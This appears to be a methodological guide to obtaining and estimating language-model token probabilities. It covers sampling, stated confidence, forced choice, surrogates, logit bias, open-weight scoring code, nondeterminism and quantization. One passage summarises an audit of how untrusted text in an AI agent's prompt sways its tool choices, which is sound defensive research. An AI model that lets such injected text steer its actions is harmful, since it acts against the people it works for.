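Estimating a probability of 0.5 with a relative error of 10% takes 100 samples. At the same relative error, a probability of 0.1 takes 900 samples, 0.01 takes 9,900, and 0.001 takes 99,900. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

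Researchers can set an upper limit on the probability of an output even if it never appears in their samples. If the output has probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 1,000 samples without the output, a researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that its probability is below 0.003.

Sampling can also replace the logprobs needed to score a given text, but it takes many draws. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes how to do this for models such as Claude. At each position, the researcher gives the model all the text so far, draws $m$ next tokens, and uses the share that match the actual token as its estimated probability. A text of 100 tokens takes 100,000 draws if $m$ is 1,000. Even then, a token with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing. If it never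 appears, its estimated probability is zero and the estimated surprisal of the whole text is infinite.

Entropy estimated from sample counts is too low on average, because a small sample misses some outputs and makes others look too common. If a model chooses among 66 books of the Bible with equal probability, the true entropy is 4.19 nats. The estimate is on average nearly 0.4 nats too low with 100 samples and about 0.03 nats too low with 1,000.

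Comparing two models by sampling is more expensive still. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, worked out how many requests it takes to estimate the total variation between two models' outputs. For texts of $n$ tokens, with at most $K$ possible tokens at each position and an error of $\varepsilon$, their methods need on the order of

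$$\frac{n^2K}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ requests with samples,} \qquad \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ with probabilities.}$$

For 100-token texts and 20 possible tokens, the ratio is 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. A better sampling method might lower it, but Price and colleagues proved that no such method could get it much below $K$, which is 20 here.

Sampled estimates can rank cases correctly and still give different values from logprobs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) estimated how likely models were to treat various entities as real, first from logprobs and then by sampling answers at a high temperature and classifying them with Claude Haiku 4.5. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.974, but the differences in belief between groups of entities were generally larger with sampling, by 19.4 percentage points in one case.

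Models such as GPT-6 Astra don't accept a custom temperature, so researchers have to sample at settings they don't control. If OpenAI uses a temperature other than 1 or excludes unlikely tokens, the counts reflect those settings rather than the model's original distribution. In the five-token example from the first section, "the" has a probability of 0.012 at temperature 1 and 0.0003 at temperature 0.5, a 40-fold difference. The $3/n$ limit has the same problem, since an output may be missing from the samples only because the host excluded its tokens. A study of such a model can report how often users would see an output, but it shouldn't convert the counts into logprobs.

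Song and colleagues rephrase the question and compare the answers to catch some of the consistent mistakes that repeated sampling misses. If equivalent questions get different answers, the model is less certain than its consistent answers to one wording suggest.

### Stated confidence

Asking a model how confident it is takes one request and works with any model that returns text. Earlier studies found that models overstated their confidence and favoured a few round numbers. In September 2026, Hsiao tested whether that was still true, using 18 models as judges of other models' writing.

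The main calibration test used 2,700 examples from AggreFact, a collection of tasks that involve judging whether a source document supports a statement. Ten models answered true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, following a rubric that defined each range. Hsiao then added two instructions. One warned the model that it had been consistently overconfident, and the other told it to argue for both answers before deciding.

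| Model | Calibration error, rubric only | Calibration error, both additions | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| o1 | 11.0% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
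| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

The warning produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration. Arguing for both answers without the warning had almost no effect on calibration. Every model gets the same warning regardless of its record, so the warning would probably make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

Hsiao calls the first five models in the table "pre-2025" and the rest "post-2025", although GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in 2025. With both additions, the newer group's average calibration error was 7.9%, compared with 6.7% for the older group. The newer models kept their accuracy under the longer instructions, while the older ones lost 1.8 points on average.

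Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval, a method that asks for a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. The comparison used summaries rated by experts and ran on the four GPT models in the table that return logprobs. G-Eval's agreement with the experts depended less on how subjective the task was on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence had that advantage on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Stated confidence's agreement with the experts rose steadily with each GPT version, while G-Eval's went up and down.

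These results support using stated confidence to score text with recent GPT models. They don't show that stated confidence is better calibrated than logprobs, because the comparison measured agreement with human ratings. The comparison also covered only one company's models.

Models are still severely overconfident when they judge long tasks. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) asked models to read the full record of an AI agent's work and state the probability that the agent had succeeded. On a set of office tasks with a success rate of 39%, GPT-5.6 Sol had a calibration error of 0.58, close to the 0.61 it would have had by stating 100% confidence every time. The open-weight Qwen-3.8 27B did only slightly better, at 0.49.

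Stated confidence can also depend on things unrelated to whether the answer is right. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave open-weight models answers and asked for the probability that each was correct. The models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones. Their confidence in a correct answer also changed with how it was written.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that prompting alone doesn't reliably remove overconfidence, but that combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help. Researchers can also ask the model for several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. The model writes this distribution over answers as text, so it may not match the distribution the model samples from.

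### Forced choice

When an API returns logprobs but can't score a given text, a researcher can ask the model a yes-or-no question that includes the text. Both "yes" and "no" are then likely to be in the top-k list, and the score is $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$.

*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) uses this method to test whether untrusted text in an AI agent's prompt, such as an outdated address, affects which tool the agent chooses and which values it enters. With open-weight models, the researchers scored the exact tool name or value. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini don't allow that, so the researchers asked these models whether the context supported a proposed choice, once with the untrusted text and once without it, and measured how much the yes-or-no score changed.

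If the method works, the score should move further in cases where the open-weight audit found more influence from untrusted text. It did for GPT-4o mini, moving an average of 3.69 in high-influence cases and 2.98 in low-influence ones. For GPT-4o, the averages were 1.41 and 1.45, so the method didn't separate the two groups. GPT-4o may respond to untrusted text differently, or the yes-or-no score may miss the effect. The test doesn't show which explanation is right.

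Open-weight models allow a more direct check because researchers can use both methods on the same model. Across 60 choices, the influence measured from yes-or-no answers correlated with direct scoring at 0.73 for a Qwen3 model and 0.76 for a Mistral model. When the direct scoring prompt was reworded, its results correlated with the original ones at 0.88 for Qwen3 and 0.84 for Mistral. Liao and colleagues describe the yes-or-no version as weaker than direct scoring and not equivalent to it.

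The two methods differ because judging a text is a different task from writing it. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 both when asked whether "Canberra" is a correct answer and when asked about "the city of Canberra", but it can't write each of those answers 99% of the time. Yes-or-no scores for different answers therefore don't have to add up to 1, and they are a poor guide to how likely the model is to produce any particular wording.

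Forced choice suits studies of the model's judgement, such as whether it accepts a claim. If the API returns no logprobs at all, a researcher can sample the yes-or-no answers, but estimating a "no" probability of 0.01 with a relative standard error of 10% still takes 9,900 samples.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is an open-weight model whose probabilities stand in for those of a closed model. Using one requires no API requests and can supply a full distribution, but that distribution is the surrogate's, so its usefulness depends on how closely the two models agree.

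In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a Meta study, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this for eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For each of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about a short passage, they took each model's log-odds, which is the logprob of one answer minus that of the other. They then calculated $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's log-odds that a straight-line fit to another's explains. Across pairs of one open-weight and one closed model, the median $r^2$ was 0.67 and the range was 0.10 to 0.85.

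Much of that agreement comes from the models choosing the same answer. The $r^2$ between Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o was 0.66 overall, but 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was true and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was false. Across all pairs of models, it was only about 0.2 among questions with the same correct answer that both models got right. A surrogate can therefore predict a closed model's answers fairly well but still poorly predict which correct answers that model gives with low confidence.

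How well a surrogate works also depends on the task. On WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, the median $r^2$ across all pairs was 0.22. Surrogates were also worse at explaining answers than at predicting them. When Chlenski and colleagues removed one sentence from a prompt and measured how the log-odds changed, the median $r^2$ between open-weight and closed models was 0.40.

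King and colleagues used the probability that Qwen-3.8 27B assigned to an agent's final action as a measure of confidence in the agent. On a set of programming tasks, this surrogate looked well calibrated, with a calibration error of only 0.10. But it was nearly useless for telling successes from failures, because its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The calibration error was low because the surrogate gave almost every attempt a confidence near 0.69, close to the agents' 73% success rate.

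Chlenski and colleagues advise measuring how well a surrogate agrees with the closed model before relying on it. Their method needs the closed model's logprobs, so they had to leave out Claude and GPT-5. For those models, a researcher could estimate the probabilities of common answers by sampling and compare them with the surrogate's. If the study needs actual probabilities, a high $r^2$ is not enough, because $r^2$ would be 1 even if the surrogate's log-odds were always twice the closed model's.

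### Shifting tokens into view with a logit bias

A logit bias, the same setting that can expose a model's hidden dimension, can also reveal the probability of any token, as Finlayson explains in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API*. The researcher adds a bias $b$ to the token's logit, large enough to bring it into the top-k list, reads its new probability $p'$, and reverses the effect:

$$p = \frac{e^{-b}p'}{1 - p' + e^{-b}p'}$$

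In the five-token example, "the" has a logit of 0 and a probability of 0.012. A bias of 5 raises its probability to 0.636, and the formula turns 0.636 back into 0.012. The bias shouldn't be much larger than necessary. If $p'$ is 0.9999, the calculation depends on the remaining 0.0001, which can be smaller than the normal variation between calls.

One request can recover $k$ tokens if all of them get the same bias. Writing $S'$ for the sum of their new probabilities, each original probability is

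$$p_i = \frac{e^{-b}p'_i}{1 - S' + e^{-b}S'}.$$

Recovering the full distribution then takes $V/k$ requests per position. With a vocabulary of $V = 200{,}000$ tokens and a list of $k = 20$, that is 10,000 requests per position, or a million for a 100-token text.

Recovering only the most likely tokens takes far fewer requests. After reading the first 20, the researcher gives them a large negative bias so that the next request returns the next 20, and ten requests give the top 200. If the known tokens originally had 95% of the probability, each new token's original probability is about 0.05 times the value the API now returns.

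OpenAI has since blocked these methods by calculating logprobs before it adds the bias. But the bias still affects which token the model outputs, so researchers can learn about hidden probabilities from the text alone.

Suppose a model must answer A or B at a temperature of 0, so it always picks the more likely answer. If A's probability is 0.8, adding $-\log(0.8/0.2)$, or −1.39, to its logit makes the two answers equally likely. So if the model still answers A after this change, A's original probability was at least 0.8. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range with each request halves that range, so ten requests locate the probability to within 0.001. Repeated sampling would need 250,000 responses to get a standard error that small for a probability near 0.5.

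Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show that one request per question is enough to measure how good the probabilities are overall. Their simplest example is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability of A and the outcome, which counts as 1 if A is correct and 0 if B is. For each question, the researcher picks a random threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and finds out whether the hidden probability $s$ reaches it. The loss is

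- $2(1-t)$ if A is correct and $s$ is below $t$,
- $2t$ if B is correct and $s$ is at least $t$,
- zero otherwise.

Averaged over all thresholds, this equals $(1-s)^2$ when A is correct and $s^2$ when B is, which is the Brier score. With 1,000 questions, the random thresholds contribute a standard error of at most 0.018. Calibration error is harder to measure this way. Plaud and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the calibration estimate shrinks with the number of questions $N$ as $N^{-2/5}$, compared with $N^{-2/3}$ when the probabilities are visible.

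In September 2026, Plaud and colleagues described logit bias as available in some APIs, citing OpenAI's documentation. Support for it in the GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models is unconfirmed. A researcher can test a model by asking it to answer A or B and adding a large bias to the answer it doesn't normally give. If the answer doesn't change, the API is ignoring the parameter. Some APIs may reject the request instead. The threshold method also needs a temperature of 0, so researchers can't use it as described with GPT-6 Astra, even if that model accepts a bias.

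### Comparing methods that use probabilities with methods that use text

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probabilities are better. Kim and Kang found that part of the disagreement comes from where researchers read the token probabilities. They took answers from five open-weight models on four question sets and measured each answer's probability after different prompts, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed.

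When answers were scored after the plain question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. When answers were scored after the prompt that had originally produced them, token probabilities reached 0.757. The choice of prompt clearly changed which method did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. An API that returns logprobs with a response gives probabilities based on the original prompt, because they are computed as the model generates the answer. A researcher who stores answers and scores them later needs to include the original prompt when scoring.

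With that prompt, token probabilities also had a lower average calibration error than stated confidence (0.308 against 0.433). This seems to conflict with Hsiao's results for recent GPT models. But in their main tests, Kim and Kang asked models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for short factual answers, while Hsiao had much larger models judge text. Neither result shows which signal is better for other tasks.

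Text-only methods can improve a great deal without access to probabilities. King and colleagues split the claim that an agent succeeded into smaller claims, asked a model for its confidence in each, and multiplied the results. The scores for all three methods in the table come from Qwen-3.8 27B, and each cell gives calibration error followed by AUROC.

| Method | Programming | Office tasks | Long tasks using written skills |
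|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Surrogate's token probabilities | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Confidence in smaller claims, multiplied | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

Splitting the claim greatly reduced calibration error but hardly changed the ranking, and on programming tasks it made the ranking worse. Some of the improvement may come just from multiplying the confidences, since ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.60, which pulls down scores that were too high. The method costs 4 to 7 cents per attempt. The comparison doesn't include the agents' own token probabilities, so it shows only that a text-only method can beat a surrogate.

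*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 text-only methods on four models and four question-answering settings. No method was best in every case. For open-ended questions, combining the model's stated confidence across several samples was among the better approaches. When the possible answers were known in advance, methods that compared those answers directly performed better.

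The best method depends on the model and task, so a researcher should compare a few on questions with known answers before choosing one. A small test can only rule out the clearly bad methods. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04, which is most of the 0.055 gap between the 0.702 and 0.757 in Kim and Kang's results.

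## Computing the full distribution from open weights

Computing the full distribution of an open-weight model takes five steps: fix the files and settings, run the model on the text, read the logits, convert them to logprobs and compute the measure. The calculation takes about ten lines of code. Most mistakes come from formatting the input incorrectly or from numerical differences as large as the effect under study.

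### Fixing the model and its input

A developer can replace the files behind a model's name, so the name alone doesn't identify the weights. On Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights, each version of a model's files has a commit hash, an identifier that changes whenever any file changes. Loading a model by its commit hash gets the same files each time. For weights from elsewhere, a SHA-256 hash of each file identifies the version used. Michaelov and colleagues also advise researchers to note the date and source of the download, keep a copy, and report their software and hardware.

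The hash should cover the tokenizer and chat template as well as the weights. A chat template is the text and special tokens that surround each message to a post-trained model. Some templates, including those of Llama 3.2 and gpt-oss, insert the current date, so the same question can produce a different prompt on a different day. Saving the final list of token IDs records the model's exact input.

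Researchers also have to choose a numerical precision. Developers usually release weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, where a model's largest logits often fall, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125. A step of 0.125 in one logit changes the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by 13%. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers (FP32) afterwards doesn't recover the lost digits. It is better to run a small model entirely in FP32, or at least the final matrix multiplication of a larger one.

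### Scoring a text in one pass

A language model's output at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so one run over a text, called a forward pass, gives a full next-token distribution after every token. If each word of "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is one token, the pass returns six distributions. The fifth, after "is", contains the probability of "Canberra", and the sixth is for whatever comes next. Each distribution therefore has to be matched with the token that follows its position in the text.

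This code scores a text with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name, commit = "Qwen/Qwen3-8B-Base", "COMMIT_HASH"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name, revision=commit)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    name, revision=commit, dtype=torch.float32, device_map="auto")

ids = tok(text, return_tensors="pt").input_ids.to(model.device)
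with torch.no_grad():
    logits = model(ids).logits[0, :-1]        # drop the last distribution
logp = logits.log_softmax(-1)                 # all logprobs, every position
token_logp = logp.gather(-1, ids[0, 1:, None]).squeeze(-1)
entropy = -(logp.exp() * logp).sum(-1)        # in nats
```

Unless the tokenizer adds a beginning-of-text token, the text's first token gets no probability, because nothing comes before it. To score an answer to a question, a researcher runs the prompt and answer through the model together and adds up only the logprobs of the answer's tokens. The same code works on text the model wrote earlier, so researchers can generate all the responses first and compute the distributions later.

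Divergence between two very similar distributions needs more care, because its true value is a small remainder left after larger positive and negative terms cancel, and rounding errors can exceed it. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with 8-bit copies of itself, using the standard divergence function in PyTorch, the library underneath Transformers. With 16-bit probabilities, the average divergence for one copy was 19% too low, and 30% of the tokens had a negative divergence, which is mathematically impossible. Another PyTorch function returned infinity for almost every token, because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for the 16-bit format and were rounded to zero.

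Setting negative divergence values to zero, the usual advice, hides only the errors that make a value negative. Repairing the function still left the values for nearly all tokens off by at least 1%, because rounding the probabilities had already removed the information needed. Yang and colleagues got accurate values by computing the divergence from the logits. For most studies, converting both models' logits to 64-bit numbers before applying the softmax is enough.

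By default, PyTorch's function averages over every vocabulary entry as well as every position, which makes the result too small by a factor equal to the vocabulary size. The "batchmean" setting avoids this, as long as each row is one position.

### Transformers and vLLM

vLLM is an open-source program that generates text much faster than Transformers, mainly by processing many requests together. The two programs differ in how they return probabilities.

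| Task | Transformers | vLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Score a supplied text | One forward pass returns every logit | `prompt_logprobs` |
| Get all logprobs while generating | `output_logits=True`, then a softmax | Raise `max_logprobs`, then request the whole vocabulary |
| Get values before temperature and filtering | `output_logits=True` | The default |
| Get values after temperature and filtering | `output_scores=True` | `processed_logprobs` or `processed_logits` |
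| Get raw logits for energy scores | `output_logits=True` | `raw_logits` |

In Transformers, `output_scores` is easy to pick by mistake. It returns values after the temperature adjustment and filters such as top_p, with excluded tokens set to minus infinity. Transformers also reads default sampling settings from the model's files, so a filter can be active even if the researcher never set one. These settings don't affect the forward pass in the code above.

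According to its guide, vLLM's current engine returns raw logprobs by default, and the `--logprobs-mode` setting selects among the four kinds of value. Researchers need the raw values to study the model's distribution, while the processed values suit studies of how the sampler behaves, such as measuring the true probability of each sampled token at a temperature of 0.7.

vLLM also limits the number of logprobs. The default maximum is 20, the same as many commercial APIs, although the researcher has all the weights. An answer in *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, explains that `max_logprobs` controls the limit. For a token outside the list, the answer suggests filling in a value such as −100 or −9999, but raising the limit to the vocabulary size makes such placeholders unnecessary.

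Another forum answer, in *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, recommends `prompt_logprobs` for scoring supplied text and comparing multiple-choice answers without generating anything. vLLM returns a dictionary for each position, a format that works well for 20 entries but not for 200,000. vLLM also reprocesses the whole prompt for each of these requests, even when it has stored results for an identical opening, so scoring 1,000 short answers about the same long document requires processing the document 1,000 times.

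For most studies, the practical approach is to generate responses with vLLM and then score them with Transformers, which keeps the full vector on the GPU, where the measure can be computed from it. The two programs won't produce exactly the same numbers, so researchers who use both should check how large the difference is.

### What to save

A full vector over a 200,000-token vocabulary takes 400 kB at 2 bytes per value. A thousand responses of 1,000 tokens each have a million positions, so storing their vectors takes 400 GB. Memory can run out before disk space, because the logits for one 4,096-token text take 3.3 GB in FP32, and the logprobs take another 3.3 GB. Computing the softmax on one block of positions at a time limits the memory needed.

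Most studies should compute their measures during the run and throw the vectors away. Entropy needs only two sums over the logits:

$$H = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_i p_i z_i$$

In the five-token example from the first section, the first term is 4.45 and the second is 3.45, which gives the same 1.00 nats as before. The first term is also worth saving because researchers can use it to compute energy scores later. The entropy, the actual token's logprob, and the top 20 tokens with their logprobs take less than 200 bytes per position, so a million positions fit in 0.2 GB.

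It also makes sense to keep full vectors for a random sample of positions, since reviewers may ask for a measure that nobody planned. Ten thousand positions take 4 GB. The researcher should save logits or logprobs instead of probabilities, because small probabilities turn into zeros in 16-bit formats. FP16 is better than BF16 here because it has three more bits of precision, so values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.016 apart instead of 0.125.

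Researchers who need every vector can save the hidden states instead. A hidden state of 4,000 numbers, taken after the model's last normalisation step, needs 8 kB, one fiftieth of the space needed for all 200,000 logits. Multiplying it by the model's final matrix rebuilds the logits. A few models, such as Gemma 2, adjust the logits after this multiplication, so the rebuilding code has to do the same.

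### Why identical requests give different numbers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A language model adds thousands of numbers for each value it computes, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different logits.

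GPU software splits sums differently for different batch sizes (the number of requests it processes together), because the fastest method for one request isn't the fastest for thirty. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ruled out the common explanation that the order is random because a GPU's cores finish at unpredictable times. Repeating exactly the same calculation on the same GPU gives exactly the same bits.

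The company asked Qwen3-235B to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The probabilities may well have varied before that point without changing which token was most likely, which is why *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) recommends measuring variation in token probabilities instead of in text.

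The size of the variation depends heavily on precision. Yang and colleagues compared a model's distributions when generating token by token, with stored results reused, to those from a single pass over the same text. The divergence was about 0.001 nats in BF16, 0.00002 in FP16 and below $10^{-9}$ in FP32. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found the same order among the formats. FP32 was almost perfectly repeatable, while BF16 varied a good deal. It also found more variation when a model was spread over more GPUs. For a small model, FP32 is the simplest remedy, although it needs twice the memory of BF16.

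The more thorough fix is to make the GPU software add numbers in the same order at every batch size, which is called batch invariance. With it, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. However, it slows generation. In a test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short responses took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program similar to vLLM, and reports an average slowdown of 34% with its two faster versions.

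The slowdown can be much greater on large models and busy servers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-invariant software cut the number of tokens produced per second by up to 74%. According to *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needs repeatable output to ten that don't can slow the whole batch by 56%. CoRun instead processes each prompt alone and pads every generation batch to the same size, so the ordinary fast software nearly always adds numbers in the same order. This gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software.

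vLLM has a batch-invariant mode too, which a researcher turns on by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature in late 2026 and lists the models its developers have tested, including Llama 3.1, many Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and both gpt-oss models.

Such a mode doesn't guarantee identical logits. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete logit vectors bit by bit under different conditions. The table gives the results for vLLM with FlashAttention 3, one of two options the paper tested for the attention step.

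| Model and mode | Same prompt in different batches: identical | Generated, then scored in one pass: identical |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, default | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 |
| Gemma 3 4B, default | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| Gemma 3 4B, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 |

Gemma 3 isn't on vLLM's list of tested models, so these failures don't contradict its documentation, but they are a reason to test the exact model before relying on the mode. SGLang's deterministic mode also failed on Gemma 3, and with one component it failed on Llama in the test comparing generation with scoring. Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti and proved mathematically that it gives the same logits however the server schedules the work. Its results matched in every test on seven models, and it generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast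 as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though more slowly than vLLM's default.

A count of identical vectors doesn't show how far apart the others are. Two vectors that differ only in the last digit of one value count as a mismatch, even though that difference would have no effect on an average entropy. All of these guarantees also apply only within one setup. Zhao and colleagues exclude from theirs any change in GPU type, software version, number format or number of GPUs per model.

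Most researchers who score texts on their own GPU don't need a special mode to get repeatable results. Running the same batches in the same order on the same machine and software should repeat the result. They still need to know how much the numbers would change on a different setup, which they can estimate by scoring a hundred texts twice, once one at a time and once in batches of 32. If the average entropy changes by 0.002 nats, this source of error is too small to explain a reported difference of 0.05 between two conditions, but it could explain a difference of 0.003.

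### What quantization does to the distribution

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, with fewer bits to save memory. It changes every probability, by an amount that varies too much between formats and models to summarize in a single figure.

For Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, *INT v.s. FP* (2025) reports divergences from the unquantized model of about 0.0003 to 0.0006 nats with the 8-bit format MXFP8 and about 0.002 to 0.012 nats with the 4-bit format NVFP4. The 8-bit values are smaller than the 0.001 nats that Yang and colleagues found between generating and scoring with one unquantized BF16 model, so for many purposes a good 8-bit version changes the distribution about as little as switching between generating and scoring does.

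Other 4-bit results are much worse. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) proposes a 4-bit format and compares it with MXFP4, which is similar to NVFP4 but shares a coarser scale across a larger block of numbers. On Qwen3-1.7B, the new format diverged from BF16 by 0.079 nats less than one MXFP4 system did, a reduction of 41% to 45%. That implies a divergence of about 0.18 nats for MXFP4 and 0.10 for the new format. The same calculation for the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gives about 0.05 for MXFP4 and 0.03 for the new format.

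In the five-token example, doubling the temperature produced a divergence of only 0.12 nats. A researcher who loads a 4-bit copy of a small model to save memory may therefore be studying a noticeably different distribution. The new figures and those from *INT v.s. FP* come from different formats and test texts, so they don't show exactly how much worse MXFP4 is than NVFP4.

Accuracy on standard tasks is a poor guide to how much quantization changes a model's output distribution. On the larger Qwen model, the new format scored an average of 0.9 points lower than MXFP4 across six tasks, even though its distribution was closer to the original. On two of those tasks, the other 4-bit systems also raised the average margin between the right answer and the wrong ones above that of the unquantized model, which would distort a study of confidence. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language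 Models* (2026) reports that a version with 5.42 bits per weight kept between 97.6% and 100.5% of the original's score on each task. Those scores are reassuring for work that needs only right answers, but they are little evidence that the probabilities were preserved.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* also measures the overlap between two distributions, $\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$. Over the full vocabulary, this equals 1 minus the total variation distance. It is easier to interpret than a divergence, since an overlap of 0.97 means 3% of one model's probability would have to move to match the other's distribution. The paper uses only the ten most likely tokens, so its figures can leave out some overlap among the less likely ones.

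Researchers who have to use a quantized model should also score a few hundred of their study's texts with the original model, and report the average divergence between the two models' output distributions and the change in the study's main measure. The original model can run slowly on borrowed or rented hardware because the sample is small.

Some models have no unquantized original to compare with. According to NVIDIA's page on Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the model with MXFP4 weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. Its 4-bit weights are the original, so the losses above don't apply to them. Those losses would apply to a further compressed copy, which a hosting company might serve.

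### Hardware and shared services

The memory for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. The intermediate results and the logits need additional memory.

| Model | Parameters | Weights | Enough hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B in BF16 | 8 billion | 16 GB | One 24 GB GPU for short texts |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | About 65 GB | One 80 GB GPU |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion for K3 | 1.56 TB | Eight NVIDIA B300 or AMD MI355X GPUs for K3 |

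LMSYS ran its tests of Qwen3-8B on a single data-centre GPU, and the model also fits on a good desktop card. Running it in FP32, as in the code above, takes 32 GB of memory. The gpt-oss-120b model is a useful middle choice. It fits on one large GPU, vLLM's developers have tested it in batch-invariant mode, and its vocabulary is close to the 200,000 tokens assumed in the storage figures above.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the leading open-weight models in late 2026, needs a whole server. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, lists the model's files at 1.56 TB, the same size as Kimi K3's, and reports running it on eight B300 GPUs. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) recommends the same number for K3. Eight B300s have 2.3 TB of memory in total (288 GB each), which leaves about 0.7 TB for everything besides the weights. Moonshot recommends 64 or more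 accelerators for K3, but a research project that scores a few thousand texts doesn't need the speed of a commercial service.

A copy of the K3 model card on Hugging Face lists 104 billion active parameters, the number the model uses for any one token. Each token therefore takes much less computation than the total parameter count suggests, but the model needs just as much memory, since the next token may use different parameters. With a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, a full vector from K3 takes 320 kB.

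Researchers without such a server can rent one by the hour, which gives them the same control as owning it. They can also apply to a shared research service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, a US project based at Northeastern University and funded by the National Science Foundation. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared GPUs and has offered Llama 3.1 405B, which few university groups could run themselves. The service runs code that researchers write with its library, NNsight, inside the model's forward pass. This code can read logits, hidden states and gradients, and it can compute the entropy on the server and return only a few numbers per position.

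The service chooses the models, software version and precision, and other users' requests may affect the batch size. A researcher should therefore ask for the commit hash and number format, and rerun a few fixed texts throughout the study. Ordinary commercial hosts typically return at most a top-k list, even when the model's weights are public, so they can't replace such a service.

### Common faults and their signs

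Most faults produce believable numbers instead of an error message. They are easier to spot with a small test set, such as 20 ordinary sentences and 20 questions that the model can certainly answer correctly in one word.

| Sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest first token is a special marker or continues the question | Missing or incomplete chat template | Apply the model's own template, including the marker that opens its reply |
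| The input starts with the same special token twice | The template and the tokenizer each added one | Turn off special tokens in the tokenizer |
| Ordinary sentences have a perplexity in the thousands | Logits matched with the wrong token | Compare each distribution with the next token |
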